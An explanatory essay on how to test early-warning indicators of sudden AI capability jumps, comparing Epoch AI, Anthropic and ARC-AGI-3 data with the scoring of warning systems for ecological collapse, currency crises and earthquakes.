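Ecologists faced these problems before AI researchers did. They want to know when a lake, fishery or coral reef is close to collapse, and each one may collapse only once. According to a widely used theory, a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements should vary more and stay high or low for longer. Rising variance is therefore a common warning signal.

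Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often early warning signals are wrong. They noted that earlier researchers had mostly tested these signals on systems known to be heading for collapse, which reveals little about false alarms.

Their method creates the missing cases from a single record. They fit two models to the data, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting towards a tipping point. They use each model to generate 500 artificial records, then calculate the warning signal for all 1,000 and count how often it appears in each group.

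They applied this to three records: a simulated population (40 observations), a water flea population that crashed in an experiment (16 observations), and Antarctic ice cores showing the approach of an ice age (121 observations). They compared the usual signal, a rise in variance, with a likelihood method that tests which of the two models fits the record better.

| Record | Signal | False alarms when it detects 90% of collapses | Collapses detected with 5% false alarms |
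|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | Variance | 49% | 25% |
| Simulated population | Likelihood | 55% | 61% |
| Water fleas | Variance | 81% | 5% |
| Water fleas | Likelihood | 35% | 34% |
| Ice age | Variance | 93% | 5% |
| Ice age | Likelihood | 0% | 100% |

In the simulated population, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of collapses also set off an alarm in about half of the stable cases, regardless of the signal used. Such an alarm multiplies the odds of a collapse by less than 2. On the two real records, rising variance did about as well as random alarms, detecting about 5% of collapses at a false alarm rate of 5%.

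Which signal is better depends on the threshold. In the simulated population, variance is slightly better when the threshold is set to catch 90% of collapses, but the likelihood method is far better when it is set to allow only 5% false alarms. At that stricter threshold, the likelihood method misses 39% of collapses, but an alarm from it multiplies the odds of a collapse by about 12, compared with 1.6 at the looser threshold.

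With 500 artificial records in each group, a rate near 50% is accurate to about 4 percentage points. That precision applies only to the two fitted models. All 1,000 artificial ice-age records come from a single real record, so generating more would provide no information about other ice ages.

### Whether real jumps resemble the simulated ones

Boettiger and Hastings describe their set-up as a "best-case scenario" because they simulated the kind of tipping point that the theory covers. *Early warning signals*, a later review by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), collects examples of other sudden shifts with no rise in variance beforehand. In one model of a food chain, slightly larger random changes in the environment wipe out the top predator, and the variance of the populations gives no warning. In another model, the variance of a prey population falls as collapse approaches, so a tester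 watching for a rise would mistake the fall for a sign of safety.

Warning signals also appear in systems where no shift follows. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the usual warning signs but have no tipping point. These systems are a counterpart to Howe's trap language, and collecting more data on one would only make the false signal clearer. Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023), in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, point out that researchers still disagree about how well the signals work on real biological data.

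A simulation can establish an indicator's error rates under the simulation's own assumptions. This is most useful when the error rates are high. An indicator that does poorly on jumps designed to suit it is unlikely to do better on real ones, so a tester can reject it without waiting years for the next jump. Low error rates are weaker evidence, because whether they hold in practice depends on the next real jump resembling the simulated ones.

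These results may not apply to real jumps in AI capabilities. Ho and colleagues simulated a single sharp bend, but Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual. Howe's jumps happen inside one training run with fixed data, while a jump across AI as a whole may come from a new training method or from several companies at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulations show a detector catching 90% of sharp accelerations and 40% of gradual ones. If half of real accelerations are gradual, its true hit rate is 65%. If nearly all are gradual, its hit rate is not much above 40%. More simulations would estimate these two detection rates more precisely, but only the record of real AI progress can show how common each kind of acceleration is.

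## The record of AI progress as a test set

AI history contains zero, one, or half a dozen capability jumps, depending on the counting rule. The best-documented candidate is a speed-up in 2024, and at least two more candidates have appeared in 2026.

### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI dated the speed-up with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale using the method that Ho and colleagues developed. The analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 but fitted lines only to the 17 that set a record on release. Epoch AI compared a single straight line with two joined lines, trying 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The record score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

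Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two standard criteria that penalise the extra flexibility. Both favoured the two joined lines, by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1, which is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence of a bend. Epoch AI did not compare the bend with a smooth exponential curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The date interval spans 17 months, almost twice the nine-month alarm window in the invented example. One reason is that only six of the 17 record-setting models came before the bend, and three of those six appeared within eight weeks of one another.

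Ho and colleagues ran their own detector on real scores as well as simulated ones. On the real scores, the detector also put the bend in April 2024, with a ratio of 1.95 between the slopes before and after it. The detector did not flag this as an acceleration because it requires a ratio above 2. With a threshold of 1.9, it would have counted the bend as a jump, but that would have been weak evidence because the detector often raised false flags in simulations.

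METR's data on task lengths suggest a similar change at a different time. Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up in those data, starting in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the doubling time for task length fell from seven months to four during 2024, a speed-up of 1.75 times. All four estimates are well above 1, but none would meet a threshold of 2.

The April date is probably too early. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Ho and colleagues note that every record-setting model after that autumn was a reasoning model. Joined lines can't represent a sudden step, so a step in September would tend to make the fitted bend earlier. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, a tester would do better to date it by their release.

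### One cause, three metrics

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four metrics: its capabilities index, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics scores. A tester with few jumps to work with might wrongly count these as three separate jumps.

However, the same reasoning models moved all three metrics. The metrics also overlap, since the mathematics index includes benchmarks that feed into the capabilities index. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for the training methods behind reasoning models because a computer can check the answers automatically. A measurement flaw could also affect all three. If harder mathematics and coding benchmarks came into use just as models trained for such tasks appeared, several indexes could start rising faster at the same time, even if AI progress in general had not sped up.

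Counting three jumps would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Suppose an indicator that is on alarm 35% of the time was on alarm when the reasoning models arrived. Random alarms would catch a single jump 35% of the time, so this success is almost no evidence that the indicator works. If the tester counts three independent jumps instead, random alarms would catch all three only 4.3% of the time, and the indicator passes the random-alarm test.

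The fourth metric, the coding test mentioned earlier, showed no acceleration. One would have been hard to detect there, and Epoch AI also suggests that recent training has not focused on working under the test's tight limits. The 2024 event is therefore best recorded as one jump, mainly in programming and mathematics. An indicator meant to warn about another ability, such as persuading people, should get no credit for predicting it.

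### Ten years of progress at once

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) uses a much stricter measure. For each new record, AI Impacts calculates how many years of progress the record represents at the earlier rate and subtracts the time since the previous record. A result of more than ten years counts as a substantial discontinuity.

AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition competition in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was not a jump by this measure. AI Impacts compared its error rate with the previous two years of results and found a gain of less than ten years' progress. Chess programs also made no such jump in annual ratings from 1984 to 2018, though they overtook the best human players during that period.

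A ten-year threshold is hard to meet in a young field. At the pace before April 2024, ten years of progress on Epoch AI's index would be 83 points. The record score rose by 50 points between December 2021 and November 2025, so even if the entire gain had come in a single day, it would not have met the threshold.

The measure is also designed to detect sudden rises in level, but the 2024 acceleration was largely a change of pace. AI Impacts notes such changes separately. A steady doubling of pace could matter a great deal to a government without producing a discontinuity. AI Impacts chose its threshold to compare technologies over long histories. For policy, it makes more sense to measure in months, because a warning is supposed to give months of notice.

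### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's system card, the report that accompanies it, tracks progress with a modified version of Epoch AI's index. It includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's public scores.

Anthropic fitted two lines to its record-setting models and placed the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, lists the resulting slopes.

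| Model at the bend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Under the rule that the ratio must be above 2, Mythos Preview is a jump only if the bend is placed at Opus 4.6 rather than at either of the other two models. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is the highest of the three but also the least reliable, because only two months separate that model from Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score uncertain, and that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the rise look larger or smaller.

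*Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 LessWrong article, estimates that Mythos Preview brought six to nine months of progress in two. It also quotes Anthropic's figures for the next model, Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend line rising 13.6 points a year, or about five months early. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, or less than one month early. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview either.

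So far this looks more like a single high point than a faster trend. The comparison is inconclusive because leaked information suggests that Mythos Preview belongs to a larger model class than Opus, and a larger class could follow its own trend.

An indicator's score also depends on what caused the jump. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that human researchers had made the advances behind Mythos Preview without significant help from AI. The indicator mentioned at the start, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems carry out on their own, stood at 1% in March 2026, too low to trigger an alarm at any reasonable threshold. The lack of an alarm counts as a miss if the test list includes all capability jumps, but as a correct result if it includes only jumps caused by automated research. A tester has to decide which list the indicator is for before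 scoring it.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, launched it in March 2026 and reported that the leading models scored under 1%. Its *Results* page lists 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, which ARC Prize called a "step-function change" in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached about 70%.

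A rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months sounds like an obvious jump, but benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve even when capability rises steadily. To correct for this, a tester can use the log-odds of the score, which rise steadily with capability if Ho and colleagues' formula holds:

log-odds = ln(score / (100% − score))

| Date in 2026 | Best score on the standard set-up | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
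| March | under 1% | below −4.6 |
| 9 July | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| 24 July | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| Early September | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| November | about 70% | 0.8 |

With every row included, progress jumps in July, with the log-odds rising by 1.6 in two weeks. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% is probably too low. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the score to the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported that the model beat Opus 5 when run with OpenAI's own set-up.

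Without that row, the log-odds rise by about one unit a month both from March to late July and from late July to September, then much more slowly. The apparent leap could therefore be fast but steady progress through the middle of the S-curve. The benchmark also did not exist before March, so there is no earlier trend to compare the rise with.

The set-up matters even more for the highest scores. With software that preserves the model's reasoning between actions, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes a gap of about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results table lists the higher score for GPT-6 next to the standard score for Opus 5. Those two scores imply a rise of 8.4 in the log-odds over the summer, compared with 1.4 on the standard set-up.

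Even on the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. A list that includes this event should give the benchmark, the set-up and the reasoning level.

### New jumps or one continuing acceleration

When large gains follow one another quickly, a tester has to decide whether to count each as a new jump or all of them as one acceleration. The answer depends on the trend the gains are compared with.

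This can be tested on the records in Epoch AI's index by applying AI Impacts' calculation with a threshold of three months instead of ten years. For example, OpenAI's o1 beat the previous record by 5.9 points in December 2024, a gain that would have taken 8.4 months at the old pace of 8.3 points a year. The previous record was three months old, so o1 arrived about five months early. Between January 2023 and December 2025, four models arrived at least three months early: Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro.

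At the newer pace of 15.5 points a year, o1 was only about six weeks early, and none of the four models qualifies as a jump. They count as separate jumps only when compared with the older trend, which had already ended. After counting a change of pace as a jump, a tester should re-estimate the trend and count only departures from the new trend as further jumps. Under this rule, all four models belong to the single acceleration of 2024.

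The choice greatly affects an indicator's score. For example, an invented rule might raise a nine-month alarm whenever three models set records on the index within 90 days. Applied to the real records, it would have raised two alarms in those three years, on 13 May 2024 and 10 June 2025.

| List of jumps, 2023–2025 | Jumps | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of progress at once | 0 | – | undefined |
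| 2024 acceleration, dated to April | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 acceleration, dated to October | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Records at least three months early, old pace | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Records at least three months early, new pace | 0 | – | undefined |

The same two alarms have a hit rate of 0%, 75% or 100%, or no hit rate at all. If the bend is dated to April, the first alarm came five weeks too late. But the interval for that date extends to August, so the bend may have come after the alarm.

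The 75% hit rate is not impressive either. The alarms cover about 44% of the three years, and random alarms covering that much time would catch at least three of the four jumps 23% of the time. The alarms and the jumps also come from the same scores, so a burst of strong models can produce both. A proper test would need an indicator measured separately from the index.

Loosening the definition of a jump is a poor way to get more data, because the added jumps are smaller, closer together and more likely to share a cause. A cautious count of the record to date is one jump, the 2024 acceleration, and a possible second, Mythos Preview. With one jump, an indicator that hits it passes the random-alarm test only if its alarms cover no more than 5% of the record, or three months in five years. With two jumps and two hits, the limit is about 22%. Few of the proposed AI indicators are likely to be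 that selective.

### Scoring forecasts instead of jumps

Another approach is to score a forecast at every model release, which requires no list of jumps. Epoch AI did this in its April 2026 study, though to compare growth curves rather than warning indicators. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola (which reaches infinity on a finite date), to the early part of each record. It then measured how far each curve's predictions were from later scores, added one more observation to the early part, and repeated the process until the data ran out. Before seeing the results, Epoch AI chose the error over the six months after the fitted data as its main measure.

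Epoch AI also tested how stable the ranking was by leaving out each observation in turn or, for daily data, a tenth of the record at a time. A curve stayed on the list of best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that progress accelerated than that it accelerated suddenly.

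A tester could adapt the method to an indicator by making two forecasts at each release, one from the trend alone and one from the trend and the indicator. If the indicator contains useful information, the second forecast should usually be more accurate. The comparison includes quiet periods as well as periods with jumps, so it also avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

Epoch AI's forecasts for the capabilities index also provide more data points. They begin in June 2024, and eight models set records between then and December 2025. The indicator would have a 3.5% probability of improving at least seven of eight independent forecasts by chance.

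But the forecasts are not independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 set records a week apart in April 2025, so six-month forecasts from those two dates share almost all of their test period. The eighteen months contain only three six-month periods that don't overlap. An indicator with no predictive value would have a 12.5% chance of improving the forecast in all three. The strength of the evidence lies between the two figures, probably closer to 12.5%.

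Release schedules can also distort the count, because a company that splits one advance into five small releases adds five data points but hardly any information. Epoch AI checked for this by repeating its analysis with daily values interpolated between releases, and its main conclusions held.

Anthropic used a related check that is closer to how an alarm would work. For each earlier release date, it recalculated the index using only the data available at the time and looked at whether the model released then would also have seemed to break the trend. The share of ordinary releases that did so would be a false-alarm rate based on real models rather than simulated ones. Restricting the data this way is important for any indicator because later benchmarks can change the scores of earlier models.

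Forecast error measures something different from a hit rate, though. An indicator can reduce its average error by following ordinary progress closely and still give no warning of a change. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and found that it only slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities. Someone who missed the best-documented jump in the record would therefore have had only a slightly larger forecast error.

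## Warning systems for financial crises and earthquakes

The AI record contains one clear capability jump and perhaps a second. Economists have scored alarms against dozens of financial crises, and seismologists have tested earthquake predictions for decades. Early results in both fields looked good, but later tests showed how much those results depended on the counting rules.

### Currency crises within 24 months

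A currency crisis is a sudden fall in a country's exchange rate, a large loss of its central bank's foreign reserves, or both. *Leading indicators of currency crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1997) proposed a warning system that many later studies have built on. The system tracks monthly indicators such as exports, share prices and the exchange rate. Each month that an indicator is beyond its threshold counts as an alarm, and the alarm is correct if a crisis follows within 24 months.

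Kaminsky and colleagues studied 72 crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. They set the threshold for each indicator at a percentile of each country's own history, choosing the percentile with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio across all the countries. For exports, an alarm meant that growth was in the lowest 10% of that country's monthly figures.

Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, tried to reproduce their results. Edison used the same public data source about two years later and found 70 crises instead of 72. The table shows some of the original figures and Edison's. An indicator caught a crisis if it gave at least one alarm in the 24 months before the crisis.

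| Indicator | Crises caught (original / Edison) | Correct alarms (original / Edison) | Noise-to-signal ratio (original / Edison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate compared with its trend | 57% / 44% | 67% / 59% | 0.19 / 0.22 |
| Exports | 85% / 77% | 49% / 39% | 0.42 / 0.52 |
| Money supply compared with reserves | 80% / 63% | 46% / 37% | 0.48 / 0.54 |
| Interest rates after inflation | 89% / 37% | 34% / 26% | 0.77 / 0.69 |
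| Lending rates compared with deposit rates | 67% / 28% | 18% / 8% | 1.69 / 2.3 |

The exchange rate and exports had the two lowest noise-to-signal ratios in both studies. Hit rates differed more between the studies. Interest rates had the best hit rate in the original study and one of the worst in Edison's. Edison attributes the differences to revised data, small differences in calculation, and the treatment of missing months and overlapping windows.

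The hit rates are also less impressive than they look. With a 10% threshold, an indicator gives an alarm in one month out of ten. If those months were scattered at random, 92% of crises (1 − 0.9²⁴) would have at least one alarm in the preceding 24 months. The exports indicator gave an alarm before 85% of crises. Real alarms come in runs, which lowers the percentage expected by chance, so exports may still have done better than chance, but the hit rate alone can't show this.

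The noise-to-signal ratio is better evidence because it compares how often alarms occur in quiet months and in pre-crisis months. In the original study, exchange-rate alarms were about five times as common in pre-crisis months as in quiet ones, and export alarms were 2.4 times as common.

*Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) extended the record to 25 countries, with 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. The ranking of indicators hardly changed. For currency crises, 27% to 29% of all months fell within a pre-crisis window, so random alarms would be correct that often. Exchange rate alarms were correct 62% of the time.

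Banking crises were harder to predict. Judged by hit rate alone, the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates was the best of the 15 monthly indicators, because it gave an alarm before every banking crisis for which data existed. But only 15.6% of its alarms were correct, compared with about 12% for random alarms.

### Edison's false alarms

Edison then added eight countries and seven indicators, which brought the record to 91 crises. Of the 21 indicators, only the exchange rate gave more correct alarms than false ones. 47% of its alarms were false, compared with 67% for exports. Edison says the false alarms occur largely because most months in the record are quiet, as the earlier formula for the share of correct alarms would predict.

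The newest indicator, growth in short-term debt relative to reserves, looked best but did no better than random alarms would. It gave an alarm before 11 of 12 crises (92%), but its threshold put 12% of months under alarm, and alarms in a random 12% of months would precede about 95% of crises. It also had a much shorter record than the other indicators, because data on this debt began only in 1986.

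Edison also combined the indicators into a probability of a crisis within 24 months, using data up to April 1995 to set the thresholds and weights. The probability never exceeded 50%. In December 1996, half a year before the Asian financial crisis, it was highest for Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil and Colombia, followed by Malaysia, the Philippines, Turkey and India. It was much lower for Indonesia and South Korea, which both had severe crises the next year.

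Edison writes that most of those eight countries later had a full crisis or persistent economic difficulties. "Difficulties" is a looser standard than the system was built to predict. By Edison's list of crisis dates, four of the eight had a crisis within 24 months, and Brazil's came one month too late, in January 1999. Someone scoring AI alarms could accidentally loosen the standard in the same way by counting an impressive product launch as a capability jump.

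A window that includes the month of the crisis can count late alarms as successes. Edison's window for Mexico's crisis of December 1994 ran from January 1993 to December 1994, and three indicators, all involving reserves, gave their only alarm in that last month. Each counts as having caught the crisis, but would have missed it under the stricter rule used for the invented example.

Edison concludes that such a system is useful for deciding which countries to examine more closely but can't replace ordinary monitoring. The system was better at finding vulnerable countries than at timing their crises. AI indicators may have the same weakness in timing. It would matter more for AI, because a list of countries ranked by risk is useful even without dates, and AI has no equivalent list.

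### Testing whether the record was luck

Kaminsky and colleagues' method searches for the threshold that best separates pre-crisis months from quiet ones. Such a search will find some separation even in meaningless data, and the noise-to-signal ratio doesn't show how much of the result came from searching. *Predicting Financial Crises* (El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz, 2013) argues that this problem had kept the method from gaining acceptance among researchers.

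They tested it with a bootstrap, generating many artificial records in which the indicators have no connection to the crises. The tester applies the whole method to each artificial record and records the best score. If the real indicator scores better than 95% of the artificial ones, its score is unlikely to be luck. The tester has to repeat the threshold search on every artificial record, because otherwise only the real indicator would benefit from a threshold chosen to fit its data.

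The artificial records also have to resemble the real one. Indicators stay high or low for months at a time, and crises often strike several countries together. Shuffling single months would destroy both patterns and make high scores from luck alone look rarer than they are. El-Shagi and colleagues therefore designed a separate bootstrap for each of their three datasets. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, adapted the approach to measure uncertainty and resampled the data in blocks that preserve links over time and between countries.

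El-Shagi and colleagues found that earlier uses of the method had produced meaningful results, and that indicators that passed the test usually did about as well on later data. They also found that composites, which combine several indicators, add value. According to their 2012 working paper, this was true even where most individual indicators were not statistically significant.

A composite can work even when its parts seem not to, because their errors partly cancel out. In an invented example, ten indicators each give an alarm in 15% of pre-crisis months and 10% of quiet months. Each has a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.67, which is hard to distinguish from 1 on a short record. If the indicators err independently, at least four give an alarm together in 5.0% of pre-crisis months and 1.3% of quiet ones, a ratio of 0.26.

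A composite has the drawback of raising fewer alarms, and its benefit shrinks if the indicators move together. AI indicators often do, since one new model can move several benchmarks at once. A composite also gives the tester more choices, such as which indicators to include and how to weight them. Edison weighted each indicator by its past noise-to-signal ratio, which is reasonable with 91 crises. With one or two jumps, equal weights fixed in advance are safer.

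### Alarms on later crises

A bootstrap shows whether luck could explain an indicator's past record, but an indicator that worked before can still fail later. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) set thresholds for nine indicators using 33 currency crises in 15 emerging economies between 1991 and 2010, then applied the same thresholds to nine crises between 2011 and 2017. The study scored quarters instead of months and counted the four quarters before each crisis as pre-crisis.

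Each indicator's rank depended on the sum of two error rates, the share of pre-crisis quarters without an alarm and the share of quiet quarters with one. Growth in foreign debt ranked first of nine indicators in the earlier period and seventh in the later one. With only nine crises, a ranking can easily change by chance, and AI has had far fewer capability jumps.

Four of the nine indicators "predicted" all nine later crises. One of them was inflation, but at the threshold that had looked best in the earlier period, its alarm was also on in 348 of the 364 quiet quarters.

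A logit model, which converts a weighted sum of many indicators into a probability, did much better. The table shows its results when any probability above 25% triggered an alarm.

| Test | Pre-crisis quarters with an alarm | Quiet quarters with an alarm | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2010, same data used to fit the model | 121 of 128 (95%) | 74 of 885 (8%) | 38% |
| 2011–2017, revised data | 27 of 35 (77%) | 35 of 361 (10%) | 56% |
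| 2011–2017, forecasts available at the time | 23 of 35 (66%) | 32 of 361 (9%) | 58% |

The last row is closest to real use. Governments publish economic figures late and then revise them, so someone predicting a crisis in 2014 could not have used the figures that researchers downloaded in 2018. Boonman and colleagues replaced many of these figures with forecasts published at the time. Between the first row and the last, the hit rate per quarter fell by almost a third, and false alarms came to outnumber correct ones. The false-alarm rate in quiet quarters barely changed, and part of the increase in the share of alarms that were false came from crises being rarer in the later period.

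The model missed the 2015 crises in Brazil and Malaysia with either kind of data. Boonman and colleagues attribute this to conditions that differed from those before earlier crises, with political scandals and a heavy dependence on commodities. New kinds of causes are an even greater problem for AI, because reasoning models drove the one well-documented jump and the next may have a different cause.

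Flexible models lose even more performance on new data. Beutel and colleagues compared logit with four machine-learning methods on 22 banking crises in 15 advanced economies. On the data used to fit the models, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a relative usefulness of 99%, compared with 51% for logit. When Beutel and colleagues predicted each quarter from mid-2005 onwards using only earlier data, logit beat the machine-learning methods, which often did worse than always or never giving an alarm.

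Holopainen and Sarlin had concluded that machine learning improves on logit, but Beutel and colleagues point out that this result came from a dataset with fewer crises. Beutel and colleagues' own test has a related weakness. Nine of its 22 crises date from the 2007–08 financial crisis or later, so the test period covers mostly one worldwide event. The test still gives a strong reason not to judge a flexible model by how well it fits past data, since a random forest trained on two AI jumps would almost certainly fit both.

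### Quiet periods before great earthquakes

Some seismologists suspect that small earthquakes become rarer in an area for years before a great one strikes. Along the ocean trenches near Japan, a systematic search found ten quiet periods lasting more than nine years between 1975 and 2012. Three came before great earthquakes, in 1994, 2003 and 2011, but the other seven did not. The search found no quiet period before a fourth great earthquake, off the Kurile Islands in 2006.

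The hit rate was therefore three out of four and the false-alarm ratio 70%. Testing this against chance also required a count of the cases with neither a quiet period nor a great earthquake, which depends on how the trenches and the record are divided. The analysis used 17 trench segments and three periods of about ten years, which gave 51 cases. If the four earthquakes had fallen among those cases at random, there would have been a 2.1% chance of at least three landing in the ten quiet ones.

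That figure depends on the number of segments. With ten segments there would be 30 cases, and the same calculation gives 9.5%. With 34 segments it gives 0.3%.

The result also depends on how long a quiet period still counts as a warning after it ends. The quiet periods before the 1994 and 2003 earthquakes lasted until the earthquakes struck, but the one before the 2011 earthquake ended in 1998, almost 13 years earlier. The analysis had no fixed alarm window and counted 2011 as a success. With a ten-year window, the record would have been two hits in four, which chance would match 17% of the time.

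### Repairing a miss in hindsight

Katsumata and Zhuang, in *A New Method for Imaging Seismic Quiescence and Its Application*, returned to the missed earthquake of 2006. The original search had used a quiet period of fixed length and the 40 earthquakes nearest to each point on the map. Katsumata and Zhuang let both vary. For N earthquakes near a point in a record of T years, the chance of a gap of d years is

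P = exp(−N · d / T)

if earthquakes occur at random at a constant rate. They calculated P for every N from 5 to 40 and kept the smallest value.

The new method found a quiet period close to where the 2006 earthquake struck, which turned the earlier miss into a hit. Within 26 kilometres of one point, 26 earthquakes had occurred in about 43 years, but none between early 1990 and mid-2005. For this 15.4-year gap, P is 0.00009.

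To test whether chance could explain this, Katsumata and Zhuang simulated 500 earthquake records with no real warning signs. In 20 of them (4%), the same search found an equally small P in the area and months before the 2006 earthquake. The simulations account for the search over N and nearby points, but not for the researchers having designed the method after the old one failed on this earthquake.

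The results also contain a false alarm. The second-smallest value of P in the area, 0.00024, came from a quiet period that had lasted 10.8 years by 1976, in almost the same place. No great earthquake followed for another 30 years. In 1979, two seismologists used that quiet period to predict an earthquake above magnitude 8 there by 1994, but the earthquake came 12 years after that deadline. Katsumata and Zhuang conclude that not every quiet period leads to a great earthquake.

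Across the whole region, values of P of at most 0.0001 formed four groups, each near a large earthquake. With that cut-off, the record appears to have no false alarms, but nobody had fixed the cut-off in advance. It falls between the 2006 value and the 1976 one, and a slightly looser cut-off would have included the false alarm.

Improving a method after it fails is normal research, but the revised method needs to be scored again on events that weren't used to revise it. If an AI indicator misses the next capability jump, someone will likewise find a version of it, or another indicator, that did rise beforehand.

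### Choosing among 210 rules

Seismologists later tested quiet periods near Japan as warnings of large earthquakes, using a fixed alarm window and a map of exactly where and when the alarm was on. They tried 210 rules, combining seven minimum lengths for a quiet period, six distances and five alarm lengths. The targets were eight earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more between 1988 and 2014.

Fifteen of the 210 rules beat random alarms at the 5% level, which is weak evidence by itself because about ten would be expected to pass even if all the rules were worthless. More encouragingly, nearly all the rules did somewhat better than chance, and the best ones had similar settings. The successful rules caught only about twice as many earthquakes as random alarms would have. Some caught all eight, but their alarms covered at least half of the record.

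The eight targets left out the largest earthquake of the period, in 2011. The method looked back only 15 years, which was too short to recognise the long quiet period before that earthquake. The researchers argued that counting it as a miss would be unfair to the hypothesis, but a user of the method would still have received no warning. For a rule that caught six of eight earthquakes with alarms on 35% of the record, counting the 2011 earthquake as a miss would raise the probability of doing at least as well by chance from 2.5% to 5.4%.

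The researchers then split the record into two halves with four earthquakes each. The rules that did best on the later half again caught about twice as many earthquakes as chance in the earlier half. Those chosen on the earlier half often caught more than three times as many as chance there, but on the later half the strictest of them mostly caught one of the four earthquakes, no better than random alarms.

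Those strict rules required 12 years of quiet. They were selected because three of the four earlier earthquakes happened to follow such long periods, and nothing in the earlier half could have shown that this was a coincidence. Someone who tried only the first split would have been reassured, while the second alone would have led them to dismiss the idea.

Neither split had enough earthquakes to settle the matter. Random alarms that cover half the record would catch all four earthquakes 6.25% of the time. The researchers estimate that about 16 earthquakes would be enough, eight for choosing a rule and eight for testing it.

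Publishing alarms in advance avoids this problem only if the alarms are precise. The developers of RTP, the earthquake method described earlier, issued alarms before the events, but other seismologists disputed whether they had fully specified the first two successful ones in time. The record was statistically significant only if those two counted. An AI forecaster who warns of "major progress soon" could face the same dispute.

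### A simple rule as the baseline

All the tests so far compare alarms with chance. Luen and Stark show that a method can easily beat chance and still be trivial. Their rule is to predict that every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, anywhere in the world, will be followed within 21 days and 50 kilometres by another at least as large. The rule uses no theory and no data except a list of earthquakes.

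They applied the rule to a worldwide list of earthquakes from 2000 to 2004, and it predicted about 5% of them. For comparison, they kept the predictions fixed and shuffled the earthquake dates many times. The rule did as well on fewer than one in a thousand of the shuffled records, so its success was highly significant by the usual standard.

The rule succeeds because earthquakes cluster. A large one sometimes comes shortly before a larger one in the same place, and shuffling the dates breaks up those pairs. The result shows that earthquake dates are not random, which seismologists already knew. The test described earlier, which moves the alarms instead of the events, has the same weakness because randomly placed alarms don't follow earlier events either.

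This is why Luen and Stark recommend the earlier comparison with a simple rule, which leaves the events as they happened. In their example, a weather forecaster has to do better than predicting rain tomorrow whenever it rains today. For a fair comparison, both methods should have equal alarm time. If the simple rule gives too many alarms, the tester can toss a weighted coin after each event and raise an alarm only on heads.

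The simple rule is harder to beat in some fields than in others. Edison lists four currency crises in Mexico between 1970 and 1995, in September 1976, February 1982, December 1982 and December 1994. A 24-month alarm after each crisis would have caught only the one in December 1982. Those alarms would have covered 22% of the record, and random alarms covering the same share would also have caught about one crisis.

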